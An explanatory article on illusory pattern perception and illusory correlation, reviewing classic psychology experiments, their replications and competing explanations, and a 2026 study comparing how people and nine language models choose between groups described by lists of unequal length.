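# Illusory pattern perception in large language models and in people

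## What illusory pattern perception is

Illusory pattern perception is the tendency to see a meaningful relationship in data that are random, unrelated or too limited to support one. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and researchers have recently begun to look for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

A simple case involves two groups of animals in an invented forest. A reader gets 26 short statements about members of Group A, of which 18 describe good deeds (a squirrel shares his winter nuts with an elderly turtle) and eight describe bad ones (a skunk steals a berry from the market). There are 13 statements about Group B, nine good and four bad. Group A has twice as many statements, but the share of good deeds is the same in both groups, about 69 percent. The reader then has to pick a teammate from one of the groups. Mai, Shao and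 colleagues gave this choice to nine language models and 100 people in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026).

The illusion would be a belief that good behaviour goes with Group A. The statements do not support this belief, because an animal's group does not help predict its behaviour. Picking Group A is not in itself an illusion, since the reader has to pick something. But if many readers favour Group A, one possible explanation is that they wrongly think it is the better group because its list is longer.

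### Whitson and Galinsky's experiments

Mai and colleagues build on a definition from the psychologists Whitson and Galinsky (2008), who described the tendency in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* as identifying "a coherent and meaningful interrelationship among a set of random or unrelated stimuli". They used it to group phenomena that others had mostly studied separately, such as seeing figures in visual noise, superstition and belief in conspiracies. Mai and colleagues extend the definition to include insufficient evidence, which changes the concept somewhat. Anyone who reports a picture in random dots is wrong, but a pattern inferred from insufficient evidence may well be real, in which case the only mistake is being more certain than the evidence justifies.

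Whitson and Galinsky hypothesized that a lack of control strengthens the tendency, because people compensate by finding order, even where there is none. They ran six experiments. In the first, participants tried to identify a concept while receiving random feedback, so their choices made no difference. These participants then scored higher on a questionnaire about the need for structure (44.9) than those who did the task without feedback (38.2).

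The second experiment followed the same frustrating task with 24 grainy "snowy" pictures. Twelve held a faint image; UT News' *Loss of control leads people to seek order through superstition ritual* (2008) mentions a chair, a boat and the planet Saturn. The researchers had used software to remove the image from the other twelve. Both groups found nearly all the real images. The low-control group reported an average of 5.16 images in the emptied pictures, and the comparison group reported 3.47.

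Later experiments lowered people's sense of control in other ways and tested other kinds of pattern. People who recalled an event they could not control saw a stronger connection between, for example, knocking on wood and a successful meeting than people who recalled being in full control. For the fourth experiment, the researchers made ten new pictures out of random dots, because the emptied ones might have kept traces of the original image. They also had everyone recall a threatening event, so that threat alone could not explain a difference. On average, the low-control group saw 2.92 images in the ten pictures and the others saw 0.92. The low-control group also suspected more conspiracy in ambiguous stories. The fifth experiment tested investment choices in a volatile or a stable stock market. In the sixth, people who recalled a loss of control saw an average of 5.44 images in the emptied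 pictures, but 3.24 if they had first filled in a scale about a value that mattered to them. A group that had recalled nothing saw 3.47.

The experiments were small, with between 25 and 50 participants in each, as implied by the reported statistics. The difference for the emptied pictures in the second experiment was only marginal (P = 0.09). Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged the small samples but argued that the consistency of the results made up for them. Francis, Tanzman and Matthews (2014), in *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science*, treated that consistency as a warning sign, because small experiments should sometimes fail to find an effect even when it is real. They estimated that if the effects were as large as reported, the probability that a set of experiments like these would all succeed was 0.008. Such a low probability suggests that some failures went unreported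 or that the analyses were too flexible, but it does not show that the claim is false.

### The failed replications

Newer experiments went against the claim. In *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, Van Elk and Lodder (2018) ran seven experiments measuring magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the detection of agents (seeing someone at work where there is nobody). They found that lowered control had no effect on any of these measures. Their Bayesian analysis, which can weigh the evidence for "no effect" as well as against it, favoured no effect. They also redid an earlier meta-analysis (a pooling of published results) and found strong signs that journals had left out studies that didn't find an effect.

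The evidence on conspiracy beliefs looks similar. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2020) reused Whitson and Galinsky's recall instructions almost word for word, with 272 people in the final analysis. The instructions lowered people's sense of control, but the low-control group scored slightly, though not significantly, lower on conspiracy thinking than the others. *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) pooled published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of −0.05 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

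The original claim can still be defended. In *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the failed replications, including van Elk and Lodder's, changed either how they lowered control or what they measured. In one, participants read 64 vignettes about having or lacking control instead of recalling an event of their own. Bukowski and colleagues also found that Whitson and Galinsky's recall task affects more than control, because recalling a helpless moment leaves people with stronger negative emotions and more mental fatigue. That may help to explain why replications fail, but it also weakens the original positive results, because emotion or fatigue could have produced them.

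So there is little reason left to believe that a temporary loss of control makes people see more false patterns. In Stojanov and colleagues' studies, people who generally feel less in control of their lives did believe more in conspiracies, but this correlation doesn't show whether one causes the other or something else causes both.

The tasks also remain usable. Seeing a boat in a picture of random dots is an illusion whatever causes it, and even the comparison groups in Whitson and Galinsky's experiments reported images that were not there. People also differ in this tendency without any experimental manipulation. Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017) found in *Connecting the dots* that seeing patterns in random coin tosses is correlated with belief in conspiracies and the supernatural. Mai and colleagues could therefore adapt the investment choice and the ambiguous stories for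 language models without relying on the theory about control.

### The formula and what an experiment can observe

Mai and colleagues turn the definition into a subtraction. Let S be the evidence, r a possible relation among the things in S, and M the subject, who may be a person or a model. The illusory pattern perception score is then

IPP(M; S, r) = E_M(S, r) − E_evid(S, r)

where E_M is the strength of the relation as the subject perceives it and E_evid is the strength that the evidence supports. A positive score is an illusion. In the forest case, r is "good behaviour goes with Group A". The share of good deeds is 18/26 in one group and 9/13 in the other, so the difference is zero and E_evid is zero too. Whatever association the subject perceives is surplus.

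The trouble is that nobody can read off E_M. It is somewhere in a person's mind or a model's computation, and the experimenter only gets an answer. Mai and colleagues therefore work with a stand-in:

D = φ(Y) − b

Here Y is the answer, φ turns it into a number that rises as the subject endorses the relation more strongly, and b is the neutral baseline, the value expected from a subject free of illusion. The forest task uses the minority-choice rate, π, the share of answers that pick the group with fewer statements. The baseline is an even split, which gives D = 1/2 − π. If 30 of 100 answers picked Group B, D would be 0.2. For stories about ambiguous events, subjects rate a connection from 1 to 7, and the baseline is 4, the point labeled "uncertain". A mean rating of 5 gives D = 1.

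The stand-in can differ from the real quantity in several ways. Someone who sees no association must still choose a group, and might break the tie by choosing the one they know more about, which raises D without any illusion. Similarly, a person may say "yes" to a snowy picture because they see a boat or merely because they are willing to guess. The baseline is also the experimenters' judgement, and a wrong baseline shifts every score. Finally, Mai and colleagues test in one direction only, so a subject who leaned just as heavily towards Group B would count as showing no illusion of this kind.

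### Hallucination, social bias and robustness

Illusory pattern perception is easy to confuse with other errors that language models make. The best known is hallucination, in which a model produces false or unsupported statements. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first images of a planet outside the solar system, although earlier images existed. Mai and colleagues distinguish hallucination, which concerns the truth of individual statements, from illusory pattern perception, which concerns the relation between them. In the forest task, for example, a model could repeat all 39 statements perfectly and still draw a false conclusion about the groups.

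The line between hallucination and illusory pattern perception is not sharp, because hallucination is a label for a faulty output and illusory pattern perception is one way of producing it. If a report states that a manager left in March and that sales fell in April, a model might summarise it as "sales fell because the manager left". The summary gets both facts right but invents the link, which makes it a clear case of illusory pattern perception. Whether it is also a hallucination depends on how the word is used. *Hallucination Diversity-Aware Active Learning for Text Summarization* (2024) counts wrongly joined causal links as a type of hallucination, and *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of annotated Arabic answers, has a category for causal errors. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, separates text that is false about the world from text that its source does not support. The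 sentence about the manager is a hallucination in the latter sense even if the manager's departure did cause the fall in sales.

Social bias is a prejudice that a model has learned from its training. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 56 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are", and found that almost all the base models favoured the writer's own group and disparaged outsiders. Such a prejudice is tied to the group's name, whereas the illusion in the forest task should depend on the number of statements. If the labels A and B were swapped, the preference should therefore move with the longer list. Mai and colleagues also distinguish bias, which they say misweighs information, from the illusion, which they say constructs a relation. This distinction is harder to uphold, because a model could construct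 the relation by giving too much weight to the longer list.

Illusory pattern perception differs from a lack of robustness, which means that a model's performance breaks down when someone alters the input, for example when a typing error in a question turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A model can perceive an illusory pattern in clean text and give the same wrong answer every time. Robustness still matters for measuring the illusion, because *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which presents a framework for giving psychological tests to language models, found that results vary strongly with the wording and order of the prompts.

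### How a model takes a psychology test

The text given to a model is called a prompt. *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024) used the instructions and questions of each test as the prompt, essentially as a person would get them on paper. Mai and colleagues gave the forest task in two rounds. The first explained the choice and asked a question to check comprehension (how many groups are there?), and the second presented the 39 statements in random order and asked for a decision. The human participants went through the same rounds.

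A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from candidates with different probabilities. Researchers therefore repeat the prompt many times and count the answers. Mai and colleagues collected 100 answers per model for each task. Since these all come from one system, they show how consistently that model leans one way. Unlike the spread among 100 people's answers, their spread does not correspond to differences between individuals.

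A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the usual method, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model has to name one of two groups and gives A a probability of 60 percent and B 40 percent. At temperature 1, about 60 answers in 100 will be A. At 0.5 about 69 will be, at 1.5 about 57, and close to zero the model names A every time. The same slight preference can therefore look mild or unanimous, so a minority-choice rate means little unless the temperature is known. Mai and colleagues used 1 for their main results. Some models don't allow the temperature to be changed. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2, one of the nine models in that study, accepts only its default of 1.

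Researchers can also ask the model to reason in writing before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) used the instruction "think step-by-step". In the forest task, written reasoning gives a model a chance to count the good and bad deeds and notice that 18 out of 26 is the same share as 9 out of 13.

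Mai and colleagues excluded replies that named no group or gave no number, although "the statements give no reason to prefer either" is arguably the best reply to the forest question. At least 90 of the 100 answers remained for every model on every task. But the prompt told the models that they must choose, so they had little opportunity to answer that the groups did not differ.

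## How people link rare traits to small groups

The forest task is a version of an experiment that the psychologists David Hamilton and Robert Gifford published in 1976. Mai and colleagues changed the story but kept the original numbers of good and bad deeds. Hamilton and Gifford built on the work of Loren Chapman, who introduced the term "illusory correlation" in 1967 after an experiment with pairs of words.

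### Chapman's word pairs

*Illusory correlations*, by DeVaughn and Ah Chuen, describes an experiment in which Chapman showed students 36 word pairs in three sets, repeating every pair equally often. A word such as "door" came with three partners ("head", "knife" and "magazine"). Afterwards the students saw the word again and estimated, as a percentage, how often each partner had appeared with it. The right answer was always a third, but students gave higher percentages to pairs with related meanings, such as "lion" and "tiger", than to pairs such as "boat" and "egg". They also overestimated how often they had seen three pairs of unusually long words, about as long as "envelope" and "sidewalk".

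The related pairs show the effect of expectation. People know that lions and tigers belong together, and they read this knowledge into the list. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2021) mentions similar everyday beliefs, such as a link between the full moon and strange behaviour. Professionals are susceptible too. *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation* (Costello, 2019) describes a study in which diagnosticians looked at drawings by psychiatric patients, each labeled with the patient's diagnosis. They reported, for example, a link between the shape of a drawn head and worries about intelligence that was not in the data.

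Stereotypes work the same way. In a 1980 experiment by Hamilton and Rose, which DeVaughn and Ah Chuen also describe, 36 people read sentences that attached traits to occupations. "Perfectionist" accountants were no more common in the sentences than "courteous" or "boring" ones, but people remembered more of the traits that fitted the stereotype.

The long words stood out in a list of short ones. Expectation cannot explain why people linked them, because nobody expects "envelope" to go with "sidewalk". Hamilton and Gifford suspected that rare events also stand out, so people might link a small group with a rare kind of behaviour even with no prior opinion of the group.

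### The 1976 experiment

Hamilton and Gifford invented two groups, called A and B, to rule out existing stereotypes. Forty students at a university in New York state, half of them women, read 39 statements, each describing a desirable or an undesirable act by a member of one of the groups.

| | Desirable acts | Undesirable acts | Total | Share desirable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (majority) | 18 | 8 | 26 | 69% |
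| Group B (minority) | 9 | 4 | 13 | 69% |

Psychologists often measure this kind of association with ΔP, the share of one outcome in the first group minus its share in the second. Kutzner (2009) describes ΔP in *Pseudocontingencies* as the usual standard for correct judgement. Here ΔP is 18/26 − 9/13 = 0, as in the forest task.

The students then rated the groups on various traits, assigned acts to one group or the other, and estimated how many of each group's acts had been undesirable. Neeson reports the average trait ratings in *Two Key Studies of Stereotypes*. On desirable traits, Group A scored 6.7 and Group B 6.0. On undesirable traits, Group A scored 4.4 and Group B 5.6, so the groups differed more on undesirable traits than on desirable ones.

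The students credited Group B with too many undesirable acts in both their assignments and their estimates. Costello converted their counts into shares, which put the undesirable share at 34 percent for Group A and 44 percent for Group B. The true figure was 31 percent for both, so most of the error concerned Group B, the smaller group. With 13 statements in that group, 44 percent means between five and six undesirable acts instead of four. The students perceived a ΔP of about 0.10, when the true value was zero.

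Hamilton and Gifford suggested that this might be one origin of stereotypes. Most people meet members of a minority less often than members of the majority, and bad behaviour is usually rarer than good behaviour. If people link the minority with bad behaviour because both are rare, they could form a negative view of a group that behaves like everyone else.

### When good deeds are the rare kind

The first experiment leaves two other explanations open. People might dislike small groups, or they might like Group A because they have read more about it, which psychologists call a mere-exposure effect. Either would make people favor Group A without any false belief about who did what.

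Hamilton and Gifford's second experiment reversed the proportions, making undesirable acts common and desirable ones rare in both groups. The students overestimated the share of desirable acts in Group B, the smaller group, and judged it more favourably than Group A. A dislike of small groups or a preference for the more familiar group would have led them to rate Group B lower. People therefore link the small group with whichever kind of act is rare, whether good or bad.

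Many later experiments used only the version with mostly good deeds, so they could not separate these explanations. Van Dessel, Ratliff and colleagues therefore ran both versions on a much larger scale in *Illusory-Correlation Effects on Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*. Participants read about two groups, "Niffians" and "Laapians", with 24 statements about one group and 12 about the other, each shown for four seconds. For half of the participants, two thirds of the statements about each group were positive, and for the other half, two thirds were negative. After exclusions, the first two experiments had 1,535 and 1,432 participants. The researchers had registered the design and analysis in advance, which left little room for choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. The illusory correlation appeared in all four of their experiments when people rated the groups directly.

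The illusory link between the smaller group and the rarer trait did not appear on three tests of automatic reactions. One was the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort names and words as fast as they can and researchers infer from their speed which group they associate more easily with positive words. *Implicit and Explicit Illusory Correlation as a Function of Political Ideology* had earlier reported more negative automatic attitudes towards the smaller group. But good deeds were more frequent throughout that study, so mere exposure could have produced the result.

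The effect on direct judgements is reliable but not large. *The moral foundations of illusory correlation*, a later replication, found effect sizes of r = 0.22 for more positive attitudes towards the majority group and r = 0.26 for the estimated percentage of negative behaviour. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one.

The effect also appears when people judge things other than people. Costello lists experiments in which the groups were shapes, letters or types of coin, and the traits were colours, shapes or marks on the coins. In *Illusory correlation in the perception of group attitudes*, participants read statements for and against an issue from residents of a large and a small town. The proportion of statements on each side was the same in both towns, but participants associated the less common opinion with the small town. This association was stronger among participants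 who held that opinion, especially if they felt strongly about it, which suggests that personal relevance can add to the effect of rarity.

### Do people remember rare events better?

Hamilton and Gifford proposed that a rare act by a member of a rare group stands out because both the act and the group are rare, so people pay more attention to it, store it better and recall it more easily when they judge the group. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, had already suggested that people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, and they applied this idea to illusory correlations. If the four bad deeds in Group B come to mind most easily, people will overestimate how many there were.

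If this explanation is right, people should remember the minority group's rare acts better than any of the other three combinations of group and act. Some evidence supports this. *Illusory Correlation* (Kummar, 2014), an honours thesis that reviews the literature, cites experiments in which people spent longer reading about the minority group's bad deeds, recalled more of them and assigned them to the group faster. This evidence comes partly from *Evidence for the Accessibility of Paired Distinctiveness in Distinctiveness-Based Illusory Correlation* (Johnson and Mullen, 1994).

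However, people can give an answer quickly or often without remembering it. A person who has forgotten who stole the berry may guess "Group B", and if Group B is correct, the guess looks like good memory. Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011), in *Illusory correlations revisited*, point out that the advantage for rare combinations did not hold up in analyses that accounted for guessing habits and the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

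Kummar's own experiment also only partly fits the explanation. Her participants remembered the minority group's rare trait better, as the explanation predicts, but unexpectedly they also remembered the majority group's rare trait better, which should cancel much of the difference between the groups. They associated the majority group with the common trait and didn't associate the minority group with any particular trait.

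The hardest result for this explanation to account for comes from a 1999 study by Shavitt and colleagues, which Kummar also reviews. They described both groups with good deeds only, so there was no rare behaviour to stand out, but people still preferred the majority group.

### Does forgetting pull estimates towards the middle?

The psychologist Klaus Fiedler proposed in 1991 that the effect can arise without people paying special attention to rare events. People forget details and mix them up, which pulls their estimates of each group's share of good deeds towards 50 percent. These errors partly cancel out over the 26 statements about the large group, but less so over the 13 about the small one, so estimates for the small group end up closer to 50 percent. When most deeds are good, this makes the small group look worse.

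The 1976 data have this form. The true share of good deeds was 69 percent, or 19 points above 50 percent. In the students' answers, the share was 66 percent for Group A, which preserves more than four fifths of that distance, and 56 percent for Group B, which preserves less than a third.

An experiment by Van Rooy and colleagues (2013), which Costello reanalyses, extended this to four groups. Three were described by 24, 12 and 6 statements, and in each case a third of the statements reported bad deeds. Participants estimated the share at 38, 47 and 47 percent. They were again most accurate about the largest group, although halving the sample from 12 to 6 made no difference. The fourth group had only two statements, both good, yet participants still estimated its share of bad deeds at 38 percent. Costello argues that moving towards the middle in this way is a sound inference from a small sample,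 not an error.

If forgetting causes the effect, it should grow when remembering is harder. Eder and colleagues report that a 1990 meta-analysis by Mullen and Johnson found stronger illusory correlations when people had more to remember, and weaker ones under conditions that help memory, such as showing the statements in a table instead of one after another. Eder and colleagues also found a stronger effect in people with a smaller working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while doing something with it. Giving people a demanding second task also strengthened the effect.

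However, some experiments have found that a heavier load weakens the effect. This explanation also fits a language model less naturally, because the model has every statement in its prompt when it answers. It could still combine the statements badly, but it does not have to recall a list that has disappeared from the screen.

### Pseudocontingency

The third explanation does not rely on the individual statements. *Pseudocontingencies* (Fiedler, Freytag and Meiser, 2008) defines a pseudocontingency as the unwarranted inference that two things are associated, drawn from how common each is on its own. Kutzner states the reasoning for the 1976 experiment as a syllogism: more people belong to Group A than to Group B, and more acts are good than bad, so Group A must be mostly good and Group B mostly bad. This inference uses only the table's totals, 26 against 13 for the groups and 27 against 12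 for the acts, and ignores the four numbers inside the table, which determine whether an association exists.

So the illusion should arise even if people never learn which group did what. Kutzner describes a 1993 experiment by McGarty and colleagues that tested this. Participants learned that one group was larger and separately read about mostly positive acts, without learning who had done them. They still connected the larger group with good behaviour. Neither better memory for rare pairs of groups and acts nor the loss of information about such pairs can explain this, because participants saw no pairs.

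Fiedler and Freytag showed in 2004 that the inference can contradict the data. *Pseudocontingencies* (Vogel, Ingendahl and McCaughey, 2022) illustrates this with medical treatments. Suppose nine of 12 patients receive Treatment X, three receive Treatment Y, and nine of the 12 recover. Six of the nine patients on X recover, as do all three on Y. The difference in recovery rates, ΔP, is 6/9 − 3/3 = −0.33, so X did worse. But someone who knows only that most patients took X and most recovered is likely to conclude that X works.

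In Fiedler and Freytag's third experiment, participants saw test results for two groups of people and later saw whether the outcomes in each group were good or bad. One test result, X, was common in the group with mostly good outcomes and uncommon in the group with mostly bad ones. Participants inferred that X goes with good outcomes, although the two were negatively related.

Vogel and colleagues then asked 50 people to judge medicines for four invented diseases. Participants first saw lists of which medicine each patient had received and later, in separate lists, which patients had improved. For one disease both Medicine X and recovery were common, and for another both were rare. In both cases X had done worse than the alternative (ΔP = −0.33), but participants judged it to be better, by 0.12 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With standard errors of 0.07, the smaller figure is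 not clearly different from zero. The comparison with the other two diseases is more convincing. For those, either X or recovery was common and the other was rare. X had done better than the alternative, but participants judged it less favourably than they had for the first two diseases (P = 0.005).

These experiments show that people can draw the inference when they have no better information. Participants in Hamilton and Gifford's experiment did have better information, because each statement named both the group and the act. Eder and colleagues came closer to that situation by asking participants to guess, for each act, whether a member of the larger or the smaller group was responsible. In some of the experiments, they told participants the answer after each guess. Participants were already linking good deeds with the larger group in their guesses after about 12 acts, when most had seen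 at most one bad deed from the smaller group. In the last experiment, participants received no answers, but the bias still appeared in their guesses and in their later ratings of the groups.

The explanations also predict different effects of practice. If the illusion arises because people have learned too little about the smaller group, it should disappear once they have seen enough of both groups. If people rely on the totals, it can continue indefinitely, since the totals stay lopsided. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* contrasts two studies from 2011. In one, the illusion emerged early and then vanished, and in the other it persisted through even longer training. Participants in the first study rated the groups every few trials, while those in the second gave ratings only at the end, so frequent ratings may have made people attend to the proportions. Kutzner also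 found in a series of experiments that the illusion persisted after extended learning.

Ernst, Kuhlmann and Vogel (2019) described the explanation as "still a matter of debate". But of the three accounts, the original one, special memory for rare pairs, has the weakest evidence, and only pseudocontingency explains the illusion when people see no pairs. Pseudocontingency also fits Van Dessel and colleagues' finding that the effect appears in considered ratings but not in automatic reactions. People may fall back on "common goes with common" when asked a question they can't answer from memory, rather than form a false belief while they read. Forgetting would then matter because it forces people to guess, so forgetting and pseudocontingency would largely complement each other as explanations.

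### Two companies and an uncertain market

In the fifth of their experiments on control, Whitson and Galinsky used two companies as the groups and added an investment decision. Some participants first read that the stock market was volatile, under the headline "Rough Seas Ahead for Investors", and the others read that it was stable, under "Smooth Sailing Ahead for Investors". They all then read 16 positive and eight negative statements about the finances of Company A, and eight positive and four negative ones about Company B, so two thirds of the statements about each company were positive. (Whitson and Galinsky state the total as 24, but these counts add up to 36.) Finally, participants chose a company to invest in and estimated how many negative statements they had read about each.

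In the volatile market, 25 percent of people chose to invest in Company B, compared with 58 percent in the stable market (P = 0.03). People had read four negative statements about Company B, but those in the volatile condition remembered an average of 5.0, while those in the stable condition remembered 3.9. Whitson and Galinsky concluded that uncertainty had created an illusory correlation between Company B and bad news, and that this drove the investment choices.

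The percentages are less reliable than they look because the groups were small. Together with the reported test statistic, they imply that five of 20 people in the volatile market chose Company B, compared with 14 of 24 in the stable one. If one more person in the volatile group had chosen Company B, the difference would not have been significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.06). The test of whether false memories explained the choices did not reach that threshold either (P = 0.07).

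The result in the stable market is also puzzling. Hamilton and Gifford's students formed an illusory correlation without anyone making them feel uncertain, so investors in the stable market should have shown some preference for Company A. They showed none, and their memory for Company B was accurate. With only 24 people, this could be chance, but the classic effect appeared in only one of the experiment's two conditions.

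An illusory correlation here is a perceived difference between the two companies, so showing one requires estimates for both. Someone who remembered five negative statements out of 12 for Company B and ten out of 24 for Company A would have exaggerated the share of negative statements about both equally. Whitson and Galinsky asked about both companies but reported the averages only for Company B.

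## How language models choose between a larger and a smaller group

Mai and colleagues gave people and language models two choices modelled on these experiments, one between the animal communities in the forest and one between two companies. In each choice, the two lists of statements contain the same share of good news but differ in length. Hamilton and Gifford asked people to estimate how many bad deeds each group had committed, but Mai and colleagues asked only for a choice, so their results show preferences more directly than beliefs.

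### The two prompts

In the first round of the forest task, Mai and colleagues tell the reader to pick a creature for the "Forest Gathering" from Group A or Group B. They say that they will deliberately give little information, that there is no right or wrong answer, and that the reader should decide only from a "general impression" of each group. This wording discourages counting, which is the surest way to discover that the groups have the same record.

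In the second round, the reader sees the 39 statements. Each bad deed counts the same, though some are more serious than others. For example, Jax the wolf dashes through a dangerous crossing without looking, while Meg the owl speaks to nobody at a feast.

In the company task, the reader plays a potential investor and sees statements supposedly taken from financial periodicals, 24 about one company and 12 about the other, as in Whitson and Galinsky's experiment. Examples are "Company B continues to impress" and "Company B is selling assets to pay off its creditors". Mai and colleagues left out the headlines about a volatile or stable market. At the end, they ask the reader to choose only one of the two stocks to buy.

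Group A has the longer list in the forest prompt, but Company B has it in the company prompt that Mai and colleagues print. They shuffled the statements but don't describe a version with the letters swapped. A model biased towards the letter A would therefore seem to favour the longer list in the forest prompt and the shorter list in the company prompt.

### What people and models chose

Mai and colleagues recruited their human participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. After exclusions, they had 99 valid answers for each task. Four of the nine models came from OpenAI. The other five were open models, which anyone can download: two Llama models from Meta, Gemma from Google, Qwen from Alibaba, and a Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further to imitate its reasoning model R1. The newest model, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025.

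The table gives the minority-choice rate, which is the share of answers that picked the shorter list. The models ran at temperature 1, and the neutral baseline is 0.50.

| | Animal communities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Llama-8B | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.28 | 0.37 |
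| Gemma-2-9B | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Average of the models | 0.15 | 0.31 |

In the forest, people split almost evenly, leaning slightly towards the company with more statements. The difference was just large enough to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. People chose that company at a rate between those that Whitson and Galinsky found in a volatile market and in a stable one.

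All nine models favoured Group A, the longer list, in the forest, most of them strongly. GPT-3.5 chose Group B only four times in 100. Qwen had the weakest preference, but it still chose Group A about twice as often as Group B.

The company results are much less uniform. Mai and colleagues name two exceptions, Llama-8B at 0.48 and Gemma at 0.66, but their table shows a third, GPT-5.2, whose rate of 0.43 does not differ significantly from an even split. Gemma clearly favoured the company with fewer statements, choosing it 66 times out of 100. Mai and colleagues count this as no illusion because they test for a bias in only one direction.

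GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 gave the clearest evidence in the experiment of a preference for the longer list, because they favoured it under either letter. GPT-3.5 picked Group A 96 times in the forest task and Company B 94 times in the company task, while GPT-5 picked them 87 and 91 percent of the time. Gemma picked A in 89 of 100 forest answers and 66 of 100 company answers, so a bias toward the letter A could explain its results.

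There is no steady trend from older to newer models. OpenAI's four models, from oldest to newest, scored 0.06, 0.21, 0.09 and 0.43 on the company task. GPT-5.2 still showed the preference on the forest task, where it picked Group B in only 12 percent of its answers.

Mai and colleagues also tested seven of the models at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. At every temperature, all seven chose the smaller animal community less often than people did. On the company task, only four stayed below the human rate at every temperature. In another variation, they told models to act as a particular kind of decision maker, such as a child, an elderly person or a college graduate. None of these roles raised the rate to the human level on either task. Models playing a child favoured the longer list more than models playing an elderly person did.

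### Three controls

The groups differ in their letters, animals and deeds as well as in the length of their lists. To separate the effects of these differences, Mai and colleagues gave four of the models three altered versions of each task.

In the first version, they shortened the longer list to match the shorter one, so each animal community had nine good and four bad deeds, and each company had eight positive and four negative statements. If length alone drives the preference, choices should now split evenly.

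In the second version, the longer list had a slightly lower share of good statements. The larger animal community had 16 good and eight bad deeds (67 percent good), while the smaller one had nine good and four bad (69 percent). The company with more statements had 14 positive and eight negative ones (64 percent positive), while the other had eight positive and four negative (67 percent).

The third version used lists of about equal length with clearly different shares of good items. One animal community had seven good and six bad deeds (54 percent good), and the other had nine and four (69 percent). One company had seven good and six bad statements, and the other had eight and four, so the first company's list was one statement longer.

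In the following table, the first three columns of numbers give the share of answers that chose the group or company whose list was originally shorter. The last column gives the share that chose the one with the lower proportion of good statements.

| Task and model | Original | Equal length | Longer list slightly worse | Equal length, different shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities, GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
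| Communities, GPT-5.2 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Communities, Llama-8B | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Communities, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Companies, GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Companies, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Companies, Llama-8B | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Companies, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

#### Equal length

With lists of equal length, six of the eight rates fall between 40 and 60 percent. Mai and colleagues take this as a sign that the particular names and deeds don't explain the main result. They are broadly right, but GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 still favoured Group A in the forest, choosing it 63 and 59 percent of the time. Both preferences are statistically significant, so something other than the difference in list length must have caused part of these models' original preference.

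The rate with lists of equal length is therefore a better baseline than 0.50. For GPT-4o in the forest, the rate fell from 0.37 with those lists to 0.05 with the original ones, so the extra statements account for about 32 percentage points. The same calculation gives 29 points for GPT-5.2, 35 for Llama-8B and 16 for Qwen.

On the company task, Llama-8B chose Company A 64 percent of the time when the lists were equal in length and 48 percent of the time in the original version, which had extra statements about Company B. The extra statements therefore moved it by 16 points, as much as they moved Qwen. Llama-8B seems to have preferred both Company A and the longer list, and in the original version these preferences roughly cancelled out. GPT-5.2 chose Company A 43 percent of the time in both versions, so the longer list made no measurable difference. Gemma was not among the four models in this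 comparison, so its preference for Company A remains unexplained.

The remaining preference may come partly from the order of the options. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites research in which models' choices between two investments changed with that order. Shuffling the statements does not remove every such effect, because the forest instructions always name Group A before Group B. But a general preference for A, or for the first option, doesn't fit GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 well, since each chose Company A only 43 percent of the time at equal length.

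The preference for Group A more likely comes from the deeds themselves. Three of Group B's nine good deeds do little for anyone else: Sunny listens to the news, Kara attends a lecture on water lilies, and Misha runs five miles a day. Most of Group A's good deeds involve helping or getting along with others, so a reader looking for a teammate could reasonably prefer Group A even if the lists were the same length.

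#### Unequal shares

When the longer list was slightly worse, seven of the eight rates of choosing the smaller group were still significantly below one half. Mai and colleagues conclude that greater representation can often override a higher share of good statements. However, the shares differed by only about three percentage points, which a reader would hardly notice without doing the arithmetic. The models also responded when Mai and colleagues removed two good statements from each longer list to create this version. GPT-4o's rate in the forest, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.22.

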